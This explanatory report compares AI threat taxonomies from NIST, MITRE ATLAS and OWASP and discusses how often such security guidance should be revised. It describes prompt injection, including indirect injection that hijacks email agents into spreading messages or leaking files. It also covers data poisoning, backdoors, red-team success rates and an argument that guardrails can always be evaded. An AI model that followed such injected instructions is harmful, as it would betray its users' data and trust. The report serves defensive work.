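# Scheduled revision of AI threat taxonomies and security guidance

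## What threat taxonomies, guidance and standards are

A threat taxonomy is an organised list of the ways to attack a system, with a name and a definition for each. Security specialists have long kept such lists for ordinary software. AI systems need their own lists because a system that learns its behaviour from data has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. For instance, an attacker can tamper with the examples it learns from or hide an instruction in a document it will read. Security guidance is based on these lists, and standards, contracts and audits are based on the guidance. Publishers have to revise the lists as attack methods change, and each revision affects whatever people have based on the previous version. Some publishers use scheduled revision, which means they commit in advance to a new edition (a dated or numbered version) at a set interval, so that readers know when to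 expect the next change.

### Three kinds of document

One of the main AI threat taxonomies comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, what the attacker wants to damage, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. Most entries have a fixed identifier so that a tool or another document can point to exactly that entry; evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022. Hyrum Anderson, one of the co-authors, said in a post by his then employer, the security company Robust Intelligence, that such a scheme organises what people know about attacks and helps people in a fast-moving field talk to each other. The authors do not claim that the taxonomy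 is complete. It covers the attacks that researchers have studied most and that work at present, so the list will go out of date.

Guidance is published security advice that is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an audit makes it binding. The NIST report is both a taxonomy and guidance, since it names attacks and suggests defences against them. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that it creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence. NIST's "Cyber AI Profile" is closer to pure guidance. It adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, as SiliconANGLE reported in *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025).

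A standard is a document of requirements, agreed by a recognised body, against which someone can check compliance. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is one: an outside auditor can certify a company against it. The practical difference from guidance lies mostly in the wording. Guidance suggests that a company consider filtering the text its AI reads; a standard requires the company to filter it and to keep records an auditor can inspect. (NIST's name is a little misleading here. The agency does issue standards that bind US federal agencies, but its taxonomy of attacks on AI is not one of them.)

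### The publishers

Besides NIST, two organisations publish catalogues that AI security teams use widely. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both list "tactics", which are the attacker's goals, and "techniques", which are the methods for reaching them.

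OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for ranked lists of ten security risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots. OWASP (2026) presents the latest edition, from August 2026, as a community-driven guide for developers, architects and security teams. A separate OWASP list covers agentic applications. The security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the LLM list is for models used as one component of an application, while the agentic list is for models that take actions, call tools and keep memory between sessions.

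ATLAS and the OWASP lists are also voluntary. All three catalogues have force only when people write them into contracts, rules or audits.

### The attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model produces a wrong output. In a well-known computer vision case, altered images caused a model to misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs.

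Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes some of the examples from which the model learns. In the backdoor version, the poisoned examples teach the model to respond to a particular pattern, and the attacker later adds that pattern to an input to set off the error. (Model poisoning is a close relative in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.)

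Privacy attacks extract information that a model should not reveal. An attacker may work out whether a person's record was in the training data, reconstruct the record, or copy details of the model. Much of this would fall under "confidentiality" in traditional security taxonomies, but Vassilev and colleagues follow the field in calling all of it "privacy".

In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text in, and indirect when the attacker plants it in a web page, email or file that the model later reads for someone else. Indirect injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, with nothing that firmly separates them. Its victim is often the model's user.

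AI agents are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, and they raise the stakes of all this. Injected text that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent carry out the attacker's task in place of the user's, or alongside it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email assistant that reads a malicious message and, on its instructions, sends similar messages to everyone in the user's contacts, so that the attack spreads like a worm. Criminals have taken an interest: according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, they are developing indirect injection tools aimed at agents. NIST has shifted its attention the same way. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its taxonomy that concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. (The draft has "super intelligence",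 or SI, where earlier NIST documents had "AI".)

### One attack in three catalogues

Suppose a company's AI assistant follows hidden instructions in a web page and forwards a customer's file to a stranger. A security analyst looks up "indirect prompt injection" to record what happened.

| Catalogue | Where the attack sits | What decides its place |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 edition | NISTAML.015, listed under availability, integrity and privacy; parts of it also at .016, .017, .027, .036 and .039 | What the attacker damages |
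| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, "Indirect", a sub-technique of AML.T0051, "LLM Prompt Injection" | What the attacker does |
| OWASP, 2026 edition | Inside LLM01:2026, "Prompt Injection" | Rank among ten risks |

The OWASP list is the quickest to use but the least precise. It puts direct and indirect prompt injection in one entry. Its entry numbers are ranks, which can change between editions, so an identifier has to include the year.

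ATLAS has a category that fits better. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a page that reproduces the ATLAS entry, lists direct, indirect and triggered forms, the last set off by a user's action or a system event. The analyst still has a choice to make, because ATLAS also has AML.T0093, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, for placing malicious prompts where an AI will read them later, for example in an email. One incident could easily involve both T0093, for planting the text, and T0051.001, the indirect form of prompt injection, for its effect on the model.

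The NIST entry takes the most work. NISTAML.015 appears three times in the index because the attack can disable a system, corrupt its output or leak its data. The section on the attack includes further identifiers. Corrupted output is .027, listed in the index as "Misaligned Outputs". Leaks from connected resources, such as a mailbox, are .039, and leaks that come from persuading the user to reveal something are .036. The text also includes .016 for attacks on availability and .017 for instructions that tie the model up in slow background tasks, but neither is in the index. Our analyst could justify .015 or .039, and perhaps also .027 if the assistant had been hijacked.

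Soon after the 2025 edition came out, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu of the Japan AI Safety Institute criticised this arrangement in *Securing AI Systems* (2025). They argued that NIST sorts attacks first by type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective, while many attack methods cut across both. For example, they wrote that .015 and .027 "describe identical attacks from different objectives" and that model poisoning has three identifiers (.011, .026 and .051). They thought such overlaps make the taxonomy less useful in practice, especially for non-specialists.

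"Identical" is a bit strong for the first example. NISTAML.027 is closer to a part of .015, since it covers only the indirect injection that corrupts output, while .015 also covers outages and leaks. Sorting by damage is useful because a hospital worried about leaks or a retailer worried about outages can go straight to the relevant attacks. But it doesn't require NIST to give one attack several identifiers. The criticism seems right about model poisoning, which could have kept a single code, as data poisoning does with .013 under both availability and integrity.

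Kiribuchi and colleagues instead sort attacks by technical method into eleven types, and they supply crosswalks, which are tables that match one framework's entries to another's. Their single entry for prompt injection matches six NIST identifiers and four ATLAS ones. A single entry is much easier to look up, but it merges direct and indirect injection, which have different attackers and some different defences. The overlap between NIST identifiers matters most when people count incidents. If one team logs hijacked assistants under .015 and another logs them under .027, a merged tally will count the same kind of incident as two different kinds.

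### From a named attack to an audit question

The name of a threat becomes useful once someone attaches a defence to it. For indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest filtering instructions out of third-party text, marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, or training the model to give some sources of instruction more authority than others. For prompt injection in general, they also relay more pessimistic advice, which is to design the system on the assumption that the model will at some point do what an attacker wants.

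The next step is to rewrite a recommended control, such as "limit what the model can do", as a requirement that a company can pass or fail. An invented example is "An agent that reads outside web pages shall not send email without a person's approval." OWASP's 2026 list helps with this step. According to Invicti, an appendix matches each of the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The nine include two NIST documents but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks, so a reader who wants to get from LLM01 to NISTAML.015 has to find another mapping or make one.

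Audit questions are at the far end of this range. TrustAtlas' *LLM01*, a page on a small site for assessing AI vendors, turns OWASP's prompt injection entry into questions that a buyer can paste into a request for proposals. The topics include a vendor's defences against injection and its adversarial testing. The site has no official standing, but this kind of conversion is typical, and it typically loses detail. For example, a vendor with one weak filter can truthfully answer that it has defences against prompt injection. The page also bears the label of OWASP's 2025 edition, which shows how a catalogue's date can end up on documents that its publisher does not control.

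None of these steps happens automatically. Vassilev and colleagues intend their taxonomy to inform other standards and future practice guides, but that depends on other people using it. MITRE's defence catalogue, D3FEND, connects attacks to countermeasures through "artifacts", the digital objects that both act upon. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*, the page for the indirect injection technique, gives the attack a name and a number but lists no artifacts yet, so nothing there connects the attack to a defence.

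### Three ways of updating

Publishers can update a document on a fixed schedule. NIST, for example, says on the web page for its 2025 taxonomy that it plans to update the report annually. The time between editions is the revision interval. A fixed interval lets readers plan and gives the publisher a deadline, but an attack that surfaces a week after publication won't be covered until the next edition unless the publisher issues an out-of-cycle update. This is a change made between scheduled editions in response to a particular event. The wait is longer than the interval alone suggests because of the production lag, the time between the last date for accepting new evidence and the day of publication.

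A publisher can also revise a document when events call for it. The text of the same NIST report gives no interval for updates. Vassilev and colleagues write only that NIST intends to update it as new developments emerge, although the web page in effect promises annual updates. Revising in response to events may be more responsive than following a schedule, but somebody has to judge which developments are big enough to justify an update, and the publisher has no deadline to meet.

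The remaining option is continuous updating, in which the publisher changes single entries as needed. D3FEND works somewhat like this, since readers are invited to contribute artifacts to entries that have none. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of constantly monitoring and updating the defences of AI systems. The announcement does not address how to publish a catalogue. Continuous change makes a catalogue harder to cite, because an auditor who cites an entry in March needs to know that it will still read the same in September. OWASP dealt with this in its 2026 appendix by pinning every mapping to a stated version of the other framework, so that later changes to that framework do not affect the references.

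## Why guidance on AI threats goes out of date

Guidance on AI threats goes out of date because developers build new kinds of systems, attackers adapt to defences, and researchers learn that an old threat is more or less serious than they had thought. These causes affect different parts of a document. A new kind of system can leave a taxonomy without an entry it needs. An attacker who gets past a filter undermines the advice to rely on that filter, and better evidence mostly changes which threats the document should prioritise.

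### New kinds of system

Early work on AI security dealt with narrow models that did one job, such as recognising images or detecting fraud. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, describes how the field then widened. From about 2020 language models became general platforms that write code, and more recently they have become agents with access to a company's files and accounts. The threats in the agenda now include an agent that attacks the computers it runs on, at the direction of an outsider who has gained influence over it. Someone drawing up a threat list for an image classifier had no reason to include this kind of attack.

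Publishers of AI security guidance have been catching up with agents for some time. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, requested information on practices for securing agents and ways of measuring their security (CAISI, 2026), which suggests that it did not think existing guidance was enough. A month earlier, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, had compared how well the main catalogues covered tools and several agents working together. They rated ATLAS as having no coverage, and NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists as having some. These ratings are open to bias because Cisco was launching a rival framework, which the same comparison rates as fully covering all seven dimensions. But the finding about agents fits with NIST's later decision to write the draft successor to its taxonomy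 around them.

The effect of a new kind of system is easy to overstate, though. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, calls agent hijacking "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem", the mixing of instructions with data. The category of indirect prompt injection could therefore stay as it was, but the account of the damage needed rewriting. CAISI's staff took AgentDojo, an open-source set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich, and added three harms it had not covered: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, copying data in bulk and sending out phishing messages. They frequently got the agent to do all three, and guidance written for chatbots would not have prepared anyone for these harms.

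### Attackers who adapt

In tests that CAISI published in January 2025, newly devised attacks on an AI agent succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest attacks already known. The model behind the agent resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had, but a buyer who judged the agent's safety by the 11% figure would have overestimated it.

The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude from October 2024, which is very old by the standards of late 2026, so neither percentage is a good guide to current agents. The gap between them will probably stay relevant for longer, because a test made up of published attacks measures resistance to those attacks, which developers have every reason to train against first.

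About a year later, CAISI helped to analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants, with at least one success against every model. Each model faced something like 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success is weak evidence of poor security, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse did not hold. One new attack on a well-defended model can therefore make the advice for many other systems out of date at once.

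Both sets of results come from red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These teams adapted their attacks to particular models, not to published guidance. It seems reasonable to expect criminals to read the guidance too, since they can learn from it which filters to expect, but these results don't show how quickly they do so. All the successful attacks belonged to a category already in the catalogues. NIST's entry for indirect prompt injection could have stayed the same after the 81% result, but any advice to test an agent with a standard set of known attacks would have needed correcting.

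### Better evidence about old threats

A document can also go out of date because measurement improves, even if the systems and attacks stay the same. AgentDojo, like many test suites, gives each attack one try. But a language model's output varies between runs, so an attacker who can easily retry has a better chance than a single try suggests. When CAISI's staff repeated the same five attack tasks 25 times each against the same agent, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

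If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly succeed. The rate reached only 80%, so attacks must have failed repeatedly in some cases and succeeded quickly in others. CAISI also pointed out that success rates and possible damage varied widely across the five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Priorities based on the average alone will therefore probably be wrong.

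This cause is easy to miss because no incident draws attention to it. A publisher that revises only when a new attack appears might leave a figure based on a single try in place for years. One of the better arguments for a schedule is that it requires publishers to review old entries even when there is no new attack.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

The evidence so far comes from particular systems at particular times. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and the lead author of its taxonomy, has argued more generally that no fixed set of defences can ever be enough. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a 1931 result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough to cover arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The final version (Vassilev, 2026) was published in the journal *IEEE Security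 & Privacy* in May 2026.

Vassilev defines "aligned" and "secure" relative to the policy of the organisation that runs an AI system on which prompts the system should refuse, because people do not agree on what counts as bad information. A system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the others, and it is secure if it withstands attempts to force it out of that behaviour. He treats all guardrails, from filters on training data to programs that monitor the output, as "checkers". A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 if and only if T is true and p is a proof that the checker can verify. For example, T could be "the policy forbids this prompt".

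Vassilev then assumes that everything an AI system decides is the result of computation and that the attacks arrive through the prompt. In the first version of the theorem, the system is also ideal, meaning it accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.

Next he shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were only finitely many, one of them would be the longest. But an attacker could put some harmless words in front of it, and the policy would still forbid the new, longer prompt, which is a contradiction.

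The theorem itself is that for any checker there is a true statement T, concerning the forbidden prompts, for which C(T, p) ≠ 1 whatever proof p anyone offers. The proof follows a version of Gödel's result that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and it goes as follows:

1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". In other words, nobody can compress x into n bits or fewer.
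2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the short ones. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt x, and it outputs that x.
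4. This search program is short. It has a fixed part plus the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part were 10,000 bits and n were a million, the whole program would be about 10,020 bits long.
5. If the program ever stopped, a program of 10,020 bits would have produced a prompt that, according to the checker, no program of a million bits or fewer can produce. The checker accepts only true statements, so this can't happen.
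6. The program therefore never stops. The checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any forbidden prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends the claim to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. He points out that this limit is too high for any organisation to test every prompt within it.

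In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof, Vassilev concludes that red teams should search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers should keep updating guardrails against what the red teams find, and organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. He does not promise that these measures will bring complete security, but aims to make new attacks so expensive to find that attackers run out of resources.

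### What the theorem does not establish

The argument is weak where it moves from unprovable statements to successful attacks. The statement in the proof is about the length of computer programs, not harm. A filter may be unable to prove that no short program produces a prompt and still recognise at once that the policy forbids that prompt. The prompts in the proof all come from a set that Vassilev defines as the ones the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the system has already stopped them.

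A filter that refuses every prompt is useless, but no adversarial prompt can get past it. Vassilev's theorem still applies to this filter, since there are true statements about program length that it can't verify. The theorem alone therefore can't imply that every guardrail can be breached. That conclusion would need a further argument about guardrails that also let ordinary requests through. Even then, a system could refuse whatever it fails to recognise as safe, so that the limits of its filter produce needless refusals instead of breaches.

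The version of the theorem for real systems has a further problem. Its proof splits into two cases. In the first, every forbidden prompt can be produced by some short program, so the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not accept the statement, but the statement is false, so the checker has not missed a truth. Also, when the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Nobody could compile that list, which is a very good practical reason to expect gaps, but logic does not make them unavoidable.

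Vassilev's informal case for the same conclusion is more convincing. Ordinary language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break into banks' encryption could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief. A filter with a limited number of rules can't reliably separate these cases, and attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways until one version gets through. Together with the competition in which all 13 models failed at least once, this makes it likely that useful guardrails will continue to let some harmful requests through. This conclusion rests on experience, though, and better defences could weaken it.

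Even if accepted in full, the theorem does not set an interval for revision. It holds for every finite set of rules, no matter how recently or how often a developer updates it. Vassilev writes only that adding newly discovered prompts to the policy "may be effective". Whether an update helps depends on facts outside the proof, such as how fast attackers find new prompts and how long they take to replace one that a developer blocks. Any interval in days or months therefore has to come from measurements.

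Vassilev's advice on guardrails doesn't carry over to taxonomies either. A single new prompt can justify a new rule in a running system, but thousands of new prompts may all belong to a type of attack that a taxonomy already contains. A company could therefore follow the advice every day for a year without needing a new edition of the taxonomy.

### The agenda of July 2026

Whether specialists regard better lists and standards as urgent is a separate question, and Gekker and colleagues collected some evidence on it. Researchers from Irregular and RAND first interviewed five senior people, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, where they added ideas and scored each project for importance. Seven of them came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Seven further experts scored the effort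 that each project would take, and the researchers counted how many serious efforts already existed. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, on the assumption that all efforts share the credit equally.

Setting AI security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness, and clarifying language through a standard taxonomy ranked ninth. By raw score they were eighth and tenth. The published ranking leaves out protocols for auditing AI companies, which had the second-highest score, and covers them under importance instead. Neither standards nor the taxonomy reached the top ten for importance. Standards scored 32.5, just below the 33.1 of the last project on the list, and the taxonomy scored 15.2. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first,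 with 46.9.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The experts gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one expert moving from a 4 to a 5 could raise a project's average by more than six points. The narrow miss for standards therefore means very little. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that they recruited largely through professional networks and that the scale may amplify extreme ratings.

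The taxonomy project that came ninth is mainly about what terms such as "AI security", "alignment" and "control" mean and how they relate, rather than a catalogue of attacks like NIST's or MITRE's. The agenda's proposed catalogue of ways AI agents could attack the infrastructure around them is part of a separate project on threat modelling, which came fifth for cost-effectiveness. The taxonomy project's ranking therefore gives little support for revising attack catalogues more often.

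The chapter on standards offers more direct support. It calls for "mechanisms for regular review", though it does not specify how often, and for continuing contact between standards bodies, developers, researchers and the operational teams who meet new attacks first. It also recommends that standards tell organisations how to handle threats that current requirements do not cover, so that a standard does not become an outdated checklist. The workshop did not vote on regular review. The experts ranked the projects, and individual authors then wrote the chapters from their own knowledge. Elsewhere the agenda warns against fixing terminology too early, because that can suppress useful differences in approach. This warning is compatible with regular review, but it is a reason for some patience, because a publisher that rushes out an edition while specialists still disagree may have to undo it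 in the next.

The agenda discloses at length that several authors have a financial interest in the results. Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits, and the disclosure lists the expansion of AI security standards among the recommendations that could enlarge its market. Two of the authors co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. In response, RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers, who saw the disclosure first and were told to look for features of the method that might favour the authors' interests. Most industry reports do less to address such conflicts. Still, a call for more standards and more review deserves less weight from a company that sells assessments than from a body with nothing to gain.

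### What stays the same

The first argument against frequent revision is that broad categories last. Cisco's framework illustrates this, although the company promises to update its taxonomy as new threats emerge. Chang and colleagues sort threats into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Below these are "procedures", the specific instructions and tools that attackers use. Chang and colleagues do not count procedures because they consider them too numerous and fast-changing to be worth cataloguing in full. They evidently expect the upper levels to last longer. That is an editorial judgement, not a measurement, but other evidence supports it. CAISI traced agent hijacking back to a very old problem, and prompt injection has kept first place in OWASP's list for language models from one edition to the next.

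If the categories last, a reader with limited time may do better to act on the existing list than to wait for a new one. Findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026 strongly support this view. The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, but it found that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. The attackers were exploiting weaknesses that security teams had known about for years, such as forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces. AI added speed, persistence and low cost, but gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The title of the agency's own post, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, summarises the finding. The agency named six of the tools and remarked that such tools come and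 go, so a guide organised around them would have aged much faster than the advice to remove old keys. NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

This is probably the most useful advice available for many organisations. A more precise name for a rare chatbot attack doesn't help a company that has left an access key in a public place, and a month of matching old identifiers to new ones takes staff away from fixing that problem.

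But the NCSC was describing attacks that use AI, where the target may be an ordinary server, while the catalogues from NIST, MITRE and OWASP list attacks on AI systems. The two can overlap, since an attacker may use one AI agent to break into another, but they need different defences. Cancelling the forgotten key keeps the intruder out, whether a person or a program found it. Cancelling a key does not help when a company's own assistant follows an instruction hidden in an email, because the assistant already has legitimate access to everything it needs to carry it out. The agency's "nearly everything" therefore can't be assumed to cover prompt injection or data poisoning.

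Some basic security practice does carry over. An assistant with access to only one mailbox can leak only that mailbox, even if an attacker hijacks it with a method nobody has catalogued. Restricting access in this way fits the third part of Vassilev's advice, on limiting damage. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend adapting proven security practice wherever it applies and developing new measures only for risks specific to AI.

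Even basic practice can need revision. On 1 December 2026, a week after its reassuring message, the NCSC published a more urgent post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a trade-press summary, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, and the NCSC wanted organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Both recommendations are old, but the deadline for fixes is now shorter, so a guide that still allows, say, two weeks for an urgent fix needs a new deadline.

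## How older security frameworks are revised

Security publishers were revising catalogues and standards long before anyone needed one for AI, and most have kept dated records of their editions. Readers can use these records to compare a publisher's stated rule for revisions with what it did. A publisher can replace a catalogue overnight, but companies need time to comply with a new standard, and their auditors have to know which edition applies on a given day.

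### ATT&CK's two releases a year

MITRE started ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, in 2013 for an internal research project. MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year, according to *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the schedule as "Bi-annually", which some readers will take to mean every two years.

The dates are more regular than this wording suggests. MITRE's *Version History* lists the numbered releases from January 2018 onwards. In the first three years, the gaps between releases ranged from 85 to 258 days. The longest came before the July 2020 release, in which MITRE divided many techniques into sub-techniques. Since 2021, MITRE has published every release in April or October, 168 to 191 days after the previous one. The shortest gap in this period, 168 days, came before version 20, which MITRE's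 *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026.

MITRE also publishes small releases between its scheduled major ones. These normally contain corrections rather than new content, and readers can identify them by their minor version numbers. For example, MITRE issued version 19.2 in August 2026, with its own release notes.

Most of the scheduled releases can be small because the next one comes soon. Between April and October 2026, the number of techniques for attacking company networks rose from 222 to 227, and the number of sub-techniques from 475 to 479. These net totals understate the work because MITRE also rewrites existing entries. The April release was more disruptive. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, it split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into two new ones.

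ATT&CK draws mainly on published reports of real intrusions, which arrive all year round, and this probably helps MITRE keep to its release dates. MITRE admits that it "can only get to so much" of this reporting, but an entry that isn't ready in April can wait until October, so no single entry needs to delay a release. Regular releases have a drawback for developers who build tools on ATT&CK. Bergeron and Robbins point out that these tools are usually tied to the version that was current when they were made, and fall behind as new versions arrive.

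### The CWE Top 25

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's catalogue of the types of software and hardware mistakes that attackers can exploit. The CWE Top 25 ranks the most dangerous of them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls the ranking an "annual list" in *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

MITRE has not always published its CWE Top 25 every year. The *CWE Top 25 Archive* contains lists for 2009, 2010 and 2011, then none until 2019. MITRE has produced one for every year from 2019 to 2025. By 28 October 2026 it had not announced a 2026 edition, but this did not indicate a delay, because an annual schedule does not fix the month and the last two lists came out in November and December.

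MITRE changed its method during the long gap between its 2011 and 2019 lists. SecurityWeek (2019) reported that it had built the 2011 list from surveys and interviews with developers, security analysts, researchers and vendors. For the 2019 list, it used a public database of known vulnerabilities. MITRE (2022) later argued that the new method was easy to repeat and more objective than "subjective surveys and opinions". The ease of repeating it may be part of why MITRE has kept updating the list yearly this time, although funding and staff must matter too.

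The ranking comes from a short formula. For a weakness X,

score(X) = Fr(X) × Sv(X) × 100.

Fr(X) is the number of recorded vulnerabilities that X caused, rescaled so that the rarest weakness in the data gets 0 and the most common gets 1. Sv(X) is the average severity of those vulnerabilities, rescaled in the same way. The formula multiplies the two numbers together and then by 100, so a weakness halfway up both scales scores 25, and a rare weakness scores close to zero however severe its vulnerabilities are. MITRE defends this in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), arguing that a mistake developers are not making does not belong on the list. That is sensible for familiar mistakes, but a new kind of mistake will usually be rare in the records for its first year or two, and the formula can't distinguish it from one that developers have stopped making.

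The list is also published months after its data cut-off. The 2025 edition covers vulnerabilities published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025, and CISA announced it on 11 December 2025, 193 days after the cut-off. The previous edition took 171 days. Help Net Security's *CWE top 25 most dangerous software weaknesses* (2024) gives its cut-off as 1 June 2024, and MITRE dates its release to 19 November. The vulnerabilities covered by the 2025 edition were therefore already between six and eighteen months old when it came out.

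MITRE spent most of that time checking causes. It first downloaded the data on 23 July 2025. Automated scanning then picked out 9,468 of the 39,080 records because their stated cause was either too vague or different from what a keyword search suggested. A tool built on a language model proposed more precise causes, which was new that year. On 19 August the team emailed the 281 organisations that had published the records, and 170 of them replied, confirming or correcting 2,459 records by 17 November. MITRE accepted corrections until 24 days before publication but no new vulnerabilities after 1 June. The six-month lag matters little to a teacher planning a course on secure programming, but someone looking for recent attacks needs a different source.

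Figures from a list that is updated every year are not necessarily comparable between editions. Up to 2024, MITRE moved every recorded cause to its nearest equivalent in a simplified set of 130, but it stopped in 2025. CWE-269, which covers poor management of user privileges, then dropped off the list with 219 vulnerabilities. MITRE (2025) calculated that it would have had 633 under the old method and would probably have stayed. Much of the drop came from the change in counting, which a manager comparing the two editions could easily have mistaken for developers getting better at managing privileges.

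The online version of MITRE's 2025 list contained wrong links between entries. MITRE corrected them in an unscheduled release on 21 January 2026 rather than waiting for the next edition (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026).

### OWASP's web list

OWASP's original Top 10, on the risks of web applications, changes much less often. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) dates the first list to 2003 and says that a new one appears every three to four years. Radboud University's *OWASP Top Ten* compares the later editions, from 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The interval between editions was three years from 2004 to 2013 and has been four years since.

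Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, told SecurityBrief that OWASP updates the list every three to four years "to provide stability and allow the industry time to focus". He added that each organisation should keep its own top ten and update it more often. This arrangement is reasonable because developers use the list for training and setting priorities, and a company that has just taught its staff ten categories gains little from a slightly different set a year later. New entries are more useful to an analyst who uses ATT&CK to describe last month's break-in.

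OWASP keeps to its revision cycle in years but is less exact about the month. In March 2025 its website still listed the new edition for the first half of the year, as Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* (2025) noted. OWASP planned to accept data until 31 July, after that period had ended, and the list first appeared on 6 November, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2025). A four-month delay matters little in a four-year cycle, but it would take up most of the time between two ATT&CK releases.

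The data was older than these dates imply. Contributors sent in test results from 2021 to 2024, covering more than 2.8 million applications, so even the newest results were about ten months old when the list appeared. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) describes using such data as "essentially looking into the past", because researchers first have to find a new type of weakness, testers have to work out how to detect it, and somebody has to automate the test and run it on many applications. This can take years, and for some risks nobody may ever find a reliable test.

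OWASP chooses eight of the ten categories from the data and two from a survey of people who work in the field. One example of the effect is the category for software supply chains, which covers attacks through the outside components and tools that developers use. It had the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for ease of attack and for damage, and respondents overwhelmingly voted it a top concern. OWASP ranked it third, while a formula that multiplies by frequency, as MITRE's does, would have placed it near the bottom.

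MITRE gave up surveys as too subjective, while OWASP keeps one to make up for gaps in its data. Survey answers can reflect last month's headlines, and a list made entirely from opinions is hard to check or repeat. But where tests lag years behind attacks, a ranking that leaves out expert opinion favours whatever is easiest to test for. OWASP's combination of data and a survey seems the better model for a field that changes quickly, as long as readers can see which entries came from the survey.

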